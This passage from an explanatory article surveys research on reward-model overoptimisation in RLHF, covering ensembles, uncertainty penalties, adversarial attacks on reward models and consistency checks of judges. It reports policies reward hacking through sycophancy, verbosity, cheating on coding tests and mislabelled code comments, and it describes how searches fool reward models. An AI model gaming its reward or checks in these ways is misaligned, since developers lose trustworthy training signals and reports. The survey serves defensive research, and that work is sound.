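- Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the mean − w × variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, and the developer chooses the weight w.

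The invented example below has five members and w = 0.5.

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain but correct | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Better but unusual | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 1.52 |
| Bad, but overrated by one member | 7.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.50 | −1.58 |

Each rule picks a different answer. Mean scoring picks the bad one because a single score of 7 outweighs the other four. Worst-case optimisation avoids the bad answer but picks the plain one, even though four of the five members rate the unusual one twice as high. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation picks the unusual answer, but would pick the plain one if w were above about 1.9.

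Both cautious rules also need the members' scores to be centred on a common zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, reports that developers often overlook this step.

### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using open models. They treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the gold standard and used its labels to train much smaller proxies, mostly with 44 million parameters. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels reversed. Each ensemble consisted of five proxies that started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their random seeds.

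The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but mean scoring did when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing it took a KL weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered the gold reward.

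With noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training under mean scoring but only about 20% under uncertainty-weighted optimisation. This is good evidence that the penalty works as intended, by keeping the policy away from answers on which the members disagree.

Eisenstein and colleagues, by contrast, found that the plain mean did as well as more cautious rules in their best-of-n tests. This may be because they chose among at most 64 candidates, and a search through thousands is more likely to find an answer that one member badly overrates. Later results for reinforcement learning were also less favourable to the cautious rules. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four-member ensembles with larger proxies and found that both rules still allowed overoptimisation (*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*).

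### How large should the deduction be?

Coste and colleagues chose w by trial and error. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives w from β, the weight of the KL penalty (λ in the earlier formulas).

They treat an answer's reward r as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. They then imagine an adversary who can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

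effective reward = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL(Q, p)]

To find this minimum, let Z be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution p × exp(−r/β) / Z, which shifts probability towards low rewards. The expression in brackets then equals β × KL(Q, Q*) − β log Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the adversary does best by choosing Q*, which leaves

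effective reward = −β log(average of exp(−r/β) under p)

If p is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula becomes

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is uncertainty-weighted optimisation with w = 1/(2β). The general formula also gives the other two rules as limits, approaching the mean as β becomes very large and the lowest score in the ensemble as β approaches zero.

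With β = 0.5, the deduction is simply the variance:

| Answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: members disagree | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B: members mostly agree | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.56 |
| C: bad, but all members overrate it | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.99 |

The penalty correctly moves B ahead of A. But C loses only 0.01, because members that share an error give similar scores. B loses slightly more, so C's lead over B grows from 0.40 to 0.43. By the formula for the best policy, training would multiply C's probability relative to B's by about 2.4, compared with 2.2 under mean scoring.

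The formula is hard to apply even to errors that the members don't share. Five scores give a poor estimate of a variance, with a typical error of 71% according to Hahami and colleagues. The estimate for A could easily be 0.3 instead of 1.0, which would give A an effective reward of 1.7 and put it back ahead of B. A policy that searches many answers will also tend to find ones whose variance the ensemble underestimates.

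The bell-curve assumption can also fail badly. In the first table, uncertainty-weighted optimisation gave the bad answer a score of −1.58, although no member scored it below 0.5. The general formula with the matching β of 1 gives it a more sensible 0.72, which still ranks it last.

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and the policy only for simplicity, and acknowledge that the two values could differ. The choice matters a great deal in practice. Coste and colleagues found that a KL weight of 0.01 worked well. At that weight the formula gives w = 50, but they reported reinforcement-learning results with w = 0.1.

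The derivation also assumes caution from the start by including an adversary. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula without one, using a Bayesian average over the uncertainty, and get μ + σ²/(2β), which rewards uncertainty. The case for subtracting therefore depends on the observation that optimisation selects for overrated answers, not on the mathematics alone.

### Estimating uncertainty with one model

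An ensemble multiplies the computation needed to score each answer, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate uncertainty with a single reward model. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on ordinary preference data to output a mean score and a standard deviation for each answer. During training, the standard deviation tends to shrink where the model predicts people's choices correctly and grow where it gets them wrong.

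The size of the deduction depends on how much the answer's score distribution overlaps with those of other answers. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means μ₁ and μ₂, the overlap is

exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (8σ²))

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's. The table shows each method's highest win rate and the training step at which it occurred.

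| Reward | Peak step | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five-member ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five-member ensemble, worst case | 896 | 50.3% |
| Five-member ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 896 | 47.8% |
| Two-output model with overlap penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline but did not raise the peak much. The two-output model delayed the decline and raised the peak substantially, using about a fifth of an ensemble's computing resources. Its uncertainty estimates were also higher for legal, mathematical and foreign-language text than for ordinary chat, while the ensembles' estimates were not.

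Measuring uncertainty by overlap treats an answer that scores far above all others as certain, so the answer largely escapes the penalty, although an extreme score is a typical sign of an exploit. With σ = 1, two answers whose means are 2 points apart overlap by 0.61, while two answers 6 points apart overlap by only 0.01.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead measure how unfamiliar an answer is. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and the method lowers an answer's score in proportion to the squared error. Larger networks reproduced the representations more accurately but were worse at spotting unusual answers.

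They tested the method with best-of-n sampling from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the highest accuracy across all values of n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
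| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. More surprisingly, selecting the most typical answer without regard to its reward (last row) beat both other methods on the two harder sets. The reward model evidently did more harm than good on those sets, so these results are weak evidence of how the penalty would work with a better reward model. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, a wrong answer that ignored the required format for the final result ranked first of 1,000 by reward but 996th with the penalty.

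No method of estimating uncertainty is clearly best. *RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble with two single-model methods, one that randomly switches off parts of the model and one that places a probability distribution over its final layer. Their ranking changed with the training data and model size. Starting from a model already trained to score answers often mattered more than the choice of method, and larger models tended to be overconfident. The comparison used fixed preference data, so it does not show which method would best prevent a policy from exploiting the reward model during training.

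### Uncertainty in the training rule

Developers can also leave the scores unchanged and make the policy learn less from uncertain ones. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) multiplies the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its score. This lets the policy move freely towards answers with reliable scores but penalises it heavily for moving towards answers with uncertain ones.

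They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this rule and 80 with the standard one, using ten reward models for the scores and a separate, larger reward model as the judge. Under the standard rule, 29% of the policies ended up worse than the model they started from, compared with 5% under the new rule. The average rewards (0.31 and 0.34) were statistically indistinguishable.

Tests with Mistral and Qwen policies also favoured the new rule, which reduced risk by 5 to 29 percentage points. In these tests, however, a language model gave each answer a range of scores. Training used a random score from the range, and the researchers treated the midpoint as the truth. The errors therefore averaged zero by design, so the tests excluded shared errors, which variance cannot reveal.

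*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a common training method that scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, but a long one full of buzzwords scores 20 and pulls the average of four answers up to 9. The long answer is 1.66 standard deviations above the average and the good one is 0.15 below it, so training reinforces the worse answer. The paper's method estimates a range for each score and shrinks the training signal when the range is wide.

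This removes most of the encouragement for the long answer. But the method compares answers with the ordinary average of 9. The good answer stays below that average, so training still slightly discourages it. The reported experiments test the reward model's predictions on fixed data, and Pan and colleagues leave fuller tests of policy training to future work.

### The cost of caution

A penalty for uncertainty can lower the scores of good but unusual answers as well as exploits, so its size matters. Sun and colleagues got their best results with a penalty weight of 10. At 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method that keeps the chosen answers close to what the language model normally writes. The method prevents a decline at large n, but they object that it also blocks answers that are better than usual.

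Dai and colleagues object that most penalties also change the scores of familiar answers, which the reward model could already judge well. They instead use the reward model's training data to learn which next tokens are plausible at each point in an answer. During training, their method gives tokens outside that set the lowest possible value and leaves the values of the others unchanged. Gold reward kept rising with proxy reward models of all three sizes they tested, even when the policy had moved far enough for an ordinary KL penalty to fail. However, the method penalizes new answers very heavily, and Dai and colleagues note that some prompts may have no familiar answers.

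### Whether the estimates survive training

All these methods estimate uncertainty before training changes the policy, which then produces different answers. Dai and colleagues found that their proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving answers containing only familiar tokens, but on 58.1% of those involving answers with unfamiliar tokens. Guessing would give 50%. The share of answers with unfamiliar tokens grew during training.

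More preference data from the starting policy may not solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere learns the approximation that best fits the answers in its training data. Even with unlimited data, that approximation is generally not the best one for the answers the policy produces later. Several such models could learn the same approximation, and the variance of their scores would fall towards zero while the error remained.

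Formal guarantees have the same weakness. Pan and colleagues prove that their ranges contain the true reward at least 90% of the time at the setting they used, but only if new answers come from the same distribution as those used to set the ranges. They acknowledge that a large shift in this distribution during training could make the ranges unreliable.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A small Qwen model was trained using a judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct as the reward. Over 25,600 answers written during training, the judge's probabilities differed from the actual rate of correct answers by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a standard judge built on the same model. The average reward also stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign of reward hacking. But the run lasted only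 100 steps, and overoptimisation in the experiments of Sun and colleagues became visible only after several hundred. The questions also had answers that could be checked against a key, which is not available when judging helpfulness or style.

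## Adversarially trained reward models

Ensembles and uncertainty penalties leave each reward model's mistakes in place and try to limit the damage. Adversarial training tries to correct the mistakes themselves, in a repeating cycle:

1. Search for poor answers to which the reward model gives high scores.
2. Pair each one with a better answer to the same prompt, and label the poor answer as worse.
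3. Add these pairs to the preference data and retrain the reward model.
4. Search again, this time against the retrained model.

Suppose a reward model gives a nonsensical answer a score of 3 and a sensible one a score of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply only a 12% chance that a judge would prefer the sensible answer. Training on this pair corrects the model strongly, because the correction grows with the size of the error. Ordinary preference data rarely contain such pairs, since the policy that wrote the answers had not been trained to produce high-scoring nonsense.

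The difficulty lies in confirming that a high-scoring answer really is poor. People could judge every candidate, but this would be slow and expensive.

### Finding errors without human labels

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use disagreement between two reward models as the sign of an error. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate policy to write answers that one model (the target) scores highly and the other scores very low. With both sets of scores on a common scale, the attacking policy's reward is

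- target's score − λ × other model's score, if the target's score is above a threshold
- target's score − C, otherwise

The threshold is the average score the target gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt. C is a large constant, so an answer that scores below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one that scores above it. The invented example below uses a threshold of 0, λ = 10 and C = 25.

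| Answer | Target's score | Other model's score | Attack reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5 | 1.4 | −12.5 |
| Bad, overrated by the target only | 1.0 | −2.0 | 21.0 |
| Bad, scored low by both | −1.0 | −2.0 | −26.0 |
| Bad, overrated by both | 2.0 | 1.8 | −16.0 |

The attacking policy learns to write answers like the second one. It also learns to avoid answers like the last one, so the method tends to miss errors that both models share.

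The large λ matters because two models can give very different scores to an answer that both rate as good. With λ = 1, an answer with scores of 4.0 and 0.9 would get 3.1, slightly more than the 3.0 for the bad answer in the second row. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two models equal weight, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%. Without the threshold, it fell to zero.

A filter then keeps only the answers that beat the threshold and cause disagreement more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. In a test with a gold reward model, disagreement correlated −0.70 with gold reward among the attacking policy's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. Strong disagreement is therefore a good sign of a bad answer. Mild disagreement is almost useless for judging quality, which Bukharin and colleagues take as a reason not to subtract uncertainty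 from every score during policy training.

They pair each attack answer with an ordinary answer that the target scored above average, and label the attack answer as worse. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data and train a reward model from scratch. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeds, so they stop.

### Attack success and policy training

The first test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 8 billion. An attack counted as a success only if the proxy scored the answer above average while the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on 93% of training prompts and all test prompts. A policy that had trained for too long against the proxy succeeded on 3% of training prompts and 1% of test prompts. Its rate was low because most of its answers were still decent, with quirks such as excessive formatting.

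The researchers also attacked three leading reward models. The table shows how often a judge preferred the answer that the target had scored lower.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each target had a different weakness, and attacks on one model mostly failed on the others. The 24% may understate the attack's success, since Llama 405B and its target come from the same model family and could share some errors.

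These figures are for reward models before adversarial training. Attack success fell with each round of retraining, but the training pairs came from the same kind of attack, so the drop shows only that the reward model had learned to resist that kind of attack.

Policy training is a better test. As scored by a gold reward model, policies trained with Adv-RM peaked only slightly higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model. The main benefit came later in training, when their gold reward held up much better. In a second experiment with human preference data, policies trained with Adv-RM stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model.

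A developer who could stop training at exactly the right moment would thus gain little from Adv-RM. But gold reward is not available in ordinary training, so developers can easily miss that moment, and a slower decline makes missing it less harmful. Adv-RM with two rounds takes 672 GPU-hours, three times the 224 needed for ordinary training. A simpler method, which adds answers to unrelated prompts to the training comparisons, was also competitive with Adv-RM, though its policies were less stable.

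### Combining several attacks

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, train reward models against several kinds of attack at once. They also test the models that search engines use to find and rank text. Their method needs no second reward model, because it assumes that random damage to an answer should not raise its score. Training adds a penalty of

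w × max(0, score of altered answer − score of original answer)²

An alteration that raises the score by 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.25w, where the weight w sets the strength of the training. There is no penalty for lowering the score. The medium strength was the one with the lowest error on held-out preference data, and the low and high strengths differed from it by at least a factor of two.

The combined version uses simple edits to characters and words, word swaps chosen using the model's parameters, inserted sentences, and small changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. It leaves out training on paraphrases, which had made little difference.

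For the test, a search program edited rejected answers for up to 512 steps, trying to raise their scores above those of the preferred answers. The table gives the results for a reward model with 3 billion parameters, trained at medium strength. Failed attacks count as 512 edits in the averages.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Edits before | Edits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 93% | 63% | 98 | 276 |
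| Swaps using the model's parameters | 95% | 65% | 94 | 272 |
| Swaps suggested by a language model | 99% | 97% | 49 | 83 |

The last row shows how far the protection transfers, because the combined training did not include that row's attack. The attack took about 70% more edits after training but still almost always succeeded.

Tamber and colleagues warn that a weak search makes a defence look stronger than it is. When they attacked a retrieval model with fewer candidates and at most 128 steps, adversarial training seemed to help much more than it did against the full search. The attack on the reward model failed after two rounds of Adv-RM, perhaps partly because the attacking policy also did not search thoroughly enough.

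They then trained Llama policies with 8 billion parameters against ordinary and adversarially trained reward models. With the same KL penalty, policies drifted furthest under the ordinary reward model and least under the high-strength one. Less drift could mean that a policy learned less, so the researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash compare the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts.

| Policies compared | KL weight | First wins | Tie | Second wins | Significant? |
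|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium strength, ordinary | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% | Yes |
| Medium strength, ordinary | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% | Yes |
| High strength, ordinary | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% | Yes |
| High strength, ordinary | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% | Yes |
| Medium strength, high strength | 0.01 | 45.6% | 11.0% | 43.4% | No |
| Medium strength, high strength | 0.02 | 42.1% | 14.7% | 43.2% | No |

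Adversarial training gave a lead of about 4 to 7 percentage points, and its strength made no clear difference. The high-strength reward model had a higher error on held-out preferences than the ordinary one but produced better policies. As in the creative-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted what happened in training.

### Editing out known exploits

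When developers know of an exploit, they may be able to remove it without retraining. A typical reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) changes only these final weights.

In the simplified example below, the list has two numbers, one for correctness and one for polish, whose original weights are 2 and 1.

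| Answer | Correctness | Polish | Original score | Polish weight 0 | Polish weight −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Correct, polished | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Flawed, plain | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Flawed, polished | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The original weights rank the polished flawed answer above the plain correct one. Setting the weight for polish to zero corrects this. Making it negative overcorrects, ranking the polished correct answer below the plain flawed one.

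Real reward models have no single number for polish. The researchers therefore take pairs in which the model preferred a flawed answer, and average the differences between the two lists of numbers. This gives a direction for each kind of exploit, and the new weights are

new weights = old weights − α × (part of the old weights that lies along the exploit directions)

With α = 1, the edit removes that part completely. The researchers chose α separately for each model, from 1.1 to 2.5, so every edited model penalises the features it used to reward. The penalty is slight at α = 1.1 and stronger than the original reward at α = 2.5.

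They tested eight reward models on 13 kinds of exploit, targeting the three or four on which each model did worst. The table shows how often the models scored the good answer higher, averaged across models.

| | Targeted exploits | Other exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 62% | 80% |
| Retrained on examples of exploits | 70% | 82% |
| Edited models | 86% | 81% |

On the targeted exploits, editing worked much better than retraining. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points over the original models and 13.7 over the better form of retraining. Their results for individual models imply somewhat larger gains. On the other exploits, editing helped less than retraining, and three of the eight models got worse, though the written summary reports an improvement for all eight.

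The edited reward models have been tested only on fixed pairs of answers. No one has yet trained a policy against them, and such a policy could learn to exploit features that the edit did not change.

### Accuracy on ordinary answers

A reward model trained to score unusual answers lower might also become worse at judging normal ones. So far the losses look small. With Adv-RM, accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, although it fell from 97.2% to 96.1% on the benchmark's ordinary chat questions. Tamber and colleagues' combined training lowered average accuracy from 63.3% to 62.9%.

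However, Bukharin and colleagues found that adding many more than 1,000 attack pairs made the final policy worse, probably because the attacks resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. Weight editing can also make a model worse in particular subjects. One edited model's accuracy on difficult mathematics questions fell from 36% to 29%, even though its average across subjects improved.

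### Exploits the search did not find

The main objection to adversarial training is that it corrects only the errors that the search finds. For Adv-RM, these are errors on which two reward models disagree. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested Adv-RM on three familiar exploits: giving in to users who dispute a correct answer, writing too much, and cheating on coding tests. The results below are for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

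| Training | Gives in to user | Average length (tokens) | Cheats on coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 142 | 4% |
| Ordinary reward model | 68% | 341 | 57% |
| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 54% | 261 | 44% |
| Adv-RM | 48% | 198 | 36% |
| Reward model retrained on exploits from a different search | 43% | 184 | 32% |

Adv-RM reduced all three exploits, but much of each remained, and a KL penalty alone achieved a good part of the reduction. Beigi and colleagues explain that reward models trained on the same data share biases, so they do not disagree about answers that use these exploits. They compared Adv-RM with their own method, which did best, so they had less reason to tune Adv-RM carefully. Still, their explanation fits the way Adv-RM rewards its attacking policy.

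Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, find a reward model's errors without relying on disagreement between reward models. They train one policy to write good answers and another to write bad ones, then use the reward model itself to steer the first towards low scores and the second towards high scores. They label each answer good or bad according to which policy wrote it, so the search can find errors that other reward models share. Some labels will be wrong, because a policy trained to write good answers will sometimes write a bad one.

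Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained reward models on four kinds of altered answers from outside the training data, such as answers with misspellings or needless repetition. On average, accuracy dropped less than it did for ordinary reward models, but it dropped slightly more on answers altered with capital letters. On unaltered answers, the retrained models got three more of 512 pairs wrong on one dataset and nine more on another. They acknowledge that no search of this kind can generate every failure.

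Protection seems to transfer best between similar exploits. Beigi and colleagues trained a detector on sycophantic answers and used it to lower the rewards for suspicious answers. This cut the average answer length in a separate test of wordiness from 347 tokens to 178, but reduced cheating on coding tests only from 61% to 48%. A detector trained on coding exploits reduced cheating on those tests to 20%. Tamber and colleagues found that transfer also depends on the model. Training only on inserted sentences made a reward model harder to fool with simple edits, but made a search-ranking model slightly easier to fool.

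Searches that produce only readable text also miss gibberish that reward models score highly. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that top-ranked reward models can score some meaningless text above good answers. They leave training against such text to future work.

### Whether exploits return after retraining

A policy can search for new errors in a retrained reward model, as it did in the old one. Beigi and colleagues therefore call retraining a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. The obvious response is to keep retraining the reward model.

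Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds, with the policy itself as the attacker. In each round, a gold model labelled new pairs of the policy's answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. Because the gold model labelled every pair, the labels could also correct errors that several proxies would have shared.

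Overoptimisation shrank over the rounds, especially when the researchers kept the preference data from every earlier round. Most versions of the procedure improved little after the third round, and all still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Restarting each round from the original policy was safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

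The reward models had at most 160 million parameters, and larger ones might leave fewer errors to exploit. But the policies were also small, and a more capable policy may find errors that these could not. Wolf and colleagues also had a gold model that could label any number of answers consistently, whereas a developer who relies on people would have to pay for new judgements in every round.

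## Consistency checks on reward models

Adversarial training depends on knowing that a high-scoring answer is poor, which is often hard to establish. Consistency checks can reveal scoring errors without the tester knowing how good an answer is. The tester changes an answer in a way that should not affect its quality, such as rewording a sentence, and has the reward model score it again. If the two scores differ a lot, at least one of them is wrong.

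Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for models whose decisions people cannot verify. One of their examples is Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human. In rare cases, rotating or mirroring a position in a way that doesn't affect the game changed the program's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. Even a beginner can see that at least one of the two estimates must be badly wrong, without being able to tell which.

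### Four checks

The first two checks below apply to any reward model. The other two matter for judges, language models that compare answers side by side.

- **Paraphrase:** Rewording an answer should not change its score. "The train leaves at nine" and "Departure is at nine o'clock" are equally good answers.
- **Format:** A correct sum should not lose points because the result appears under a heading instead of in a box.
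- **Order:** If a judge prefers answer A when it sees A first, it should still prefer A when it sees B first.
- **Transitivity:** If A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. A judge that prefers a detailed answer to a short one, the short one to a funny one, and the funny one to the detailed one has no favourite.

An ordinary reward model automatically passes the order and transitivity checks. It scores each answer separately, so the order in which answers are presented cannot affect the scores, and ranking answers by score cannot put A above B, B above C and C above A.

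### reWordBench

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied such checks to leading reward models. It used three kinds of transformation, 28 in total, to alter RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. Controlled transformations add fixed text or symbols, such as ten quotation marks on each side of an answer. Naturalistic ones imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases, and text translated into Spanish and back. Targeted ones, such as renaming the variables in a program, apply to a single subject.

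Some of these changes make an answer slightly worse, so a lower score can be justified. The researchers therefore looked mainly at rankings, because the better of two answers should still rank higher when both contain typos.

They tested ten of RewardBench's top models, which have 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Seven give each answer a score, and three are language models that choose between two answers. The table shows how often three of the ten picked the better answer before and after a change.

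| Change | Skywork-Reward, 8 billion | InternLM2, 20 billion | Skywork-Critic, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 93% → 92% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Formats of mathematics answers swapped | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| Misleading comments in code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
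| Other answer's code added at the end | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% | 99% → 49% |

The mathematics result exposes a flaw in RewardBench. In its mathematics problems, every preferred solution has its final answer in a box and every rejected one has it under a heading, so a model can pick the preferred solution without checking any mathematics.

The researchers added misleading comments by writing "bad" after each line of the better program and "good" after each line of the worse one. Eight of the ten models then did worse than guessing. Writing "bad" in both programs changed accuracy by at most 7 points for eight of the ten, so the models were mostly reacting to the labels. Accuracy below 50% is especially dangerous in training, because a policy could raise its reward just by praising its own code.

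Some of the other drops may overstate the problem. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small number by hand, so a few may have changed the meaning.

### The paraphrase penalty

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. For a prompt x, an answer y with a human rating s, and a paraphrase y′, training minimises

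(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first term keeps the score close to the human rating, and the second penalises any difference between the scores for the two wordings. Suppose the rating is 3 and the model scores the answer 2.8 and the paraphrase 2.3. With α = 10, the value the researchers used, the total is 0.04 + 2.5 = 2.54. If both wordings scored 2.8, the total would be 0.04. This penalty applies whichever wording scores higher, whereas the one Tamber and colleagues used against adversarial edits applied only when an edit raised the score.

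The paraphrases might also help simply as extra training data. To test this, the researchers trained another model with each paraphrase added as a separate answer with the same rating as the original. The table gives accuracy before and after the transformations.

| RewardBench subset | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra data | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
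| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On harder chat, the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy between the original and altered answers, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But over half of this improvement came from lower accuracy on the original answers. Accuracy on the altered answers rose by only 3.6 points, and on safety it fell. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on the original RewardBench partly reflects shortcuts, so losing some of it may do no harm. This is plausible for mathematics, where the shortcut is known, but less clear for safety.

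Although the model was trained on paraphrases, the penalty hardly helped with them on harder chat, where the drop shrank from 6.6 points to 6.4. For all other changes, the drop shrank from 17.1 points to 8.9. Training on paraphrases seems to have made the model less sensitive to surface changes in general.

The penalty also led to better answers. The researchers used the new reward model to choose the best of 64 answers per prompt (best-of-n sampling), and in another test they fine-tuned a language model on answers chosen this way. According to a Llama judge, the results beat those from an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of cases. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the win rates were 58% and 57% for best-of-n sampling and 52% for fine-tuning. Each figure is based on only 100 to 250 pairs, so the fine-tuning result could easily be a tie. Neither test used reinforcement learning, which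 would have optimized against the reward model much harder.

### Judges that depend on order or go in circles

A judge can give nearly the same verdicts every time and still be biased by the order of the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, had a reliability of 0.992 when it judged the same pairs again, but it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, so it was mostly repeating the same bias. Among the 16 judges tested for consistency, swapping the order of the answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on ordinary chat and 17% on harder questions with objectively correct answers.

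Newer judges seem less affected by order. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, counted how many verdicts changed after a swap, then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. The difference was at most 6 per 100 verdicts for five language models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two from 2024. But order still affected all eight typed decision models they tested, which are cheaper judges that return probabilities instead of text. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities eliminates this bias but doubles the cost.

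Tone is harder to deal with. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and tone also affected the 2026 language models' judgments. Some of the rewritten answers may have been less clear, so bias may not explain all of the effect.

Lukassen and colleagues also found that a cue can change a judge's probability without changing its verdict. In four of their tests, including order and tone, the typical typed decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts while the verdict stayed the same. Checking only verdicts misses these changes, but a policy trained on the probabilities could exploit them.

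Judges can also fail the transitivity check. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) reports that language models often have circular preferences when they rank options. This need not be random error. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains such circles as a mixture of several rankings, each coherent by itself. Suppose a judge uses one of three standards, each a third of the time:

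| Standard | Ranking |
|---|---|
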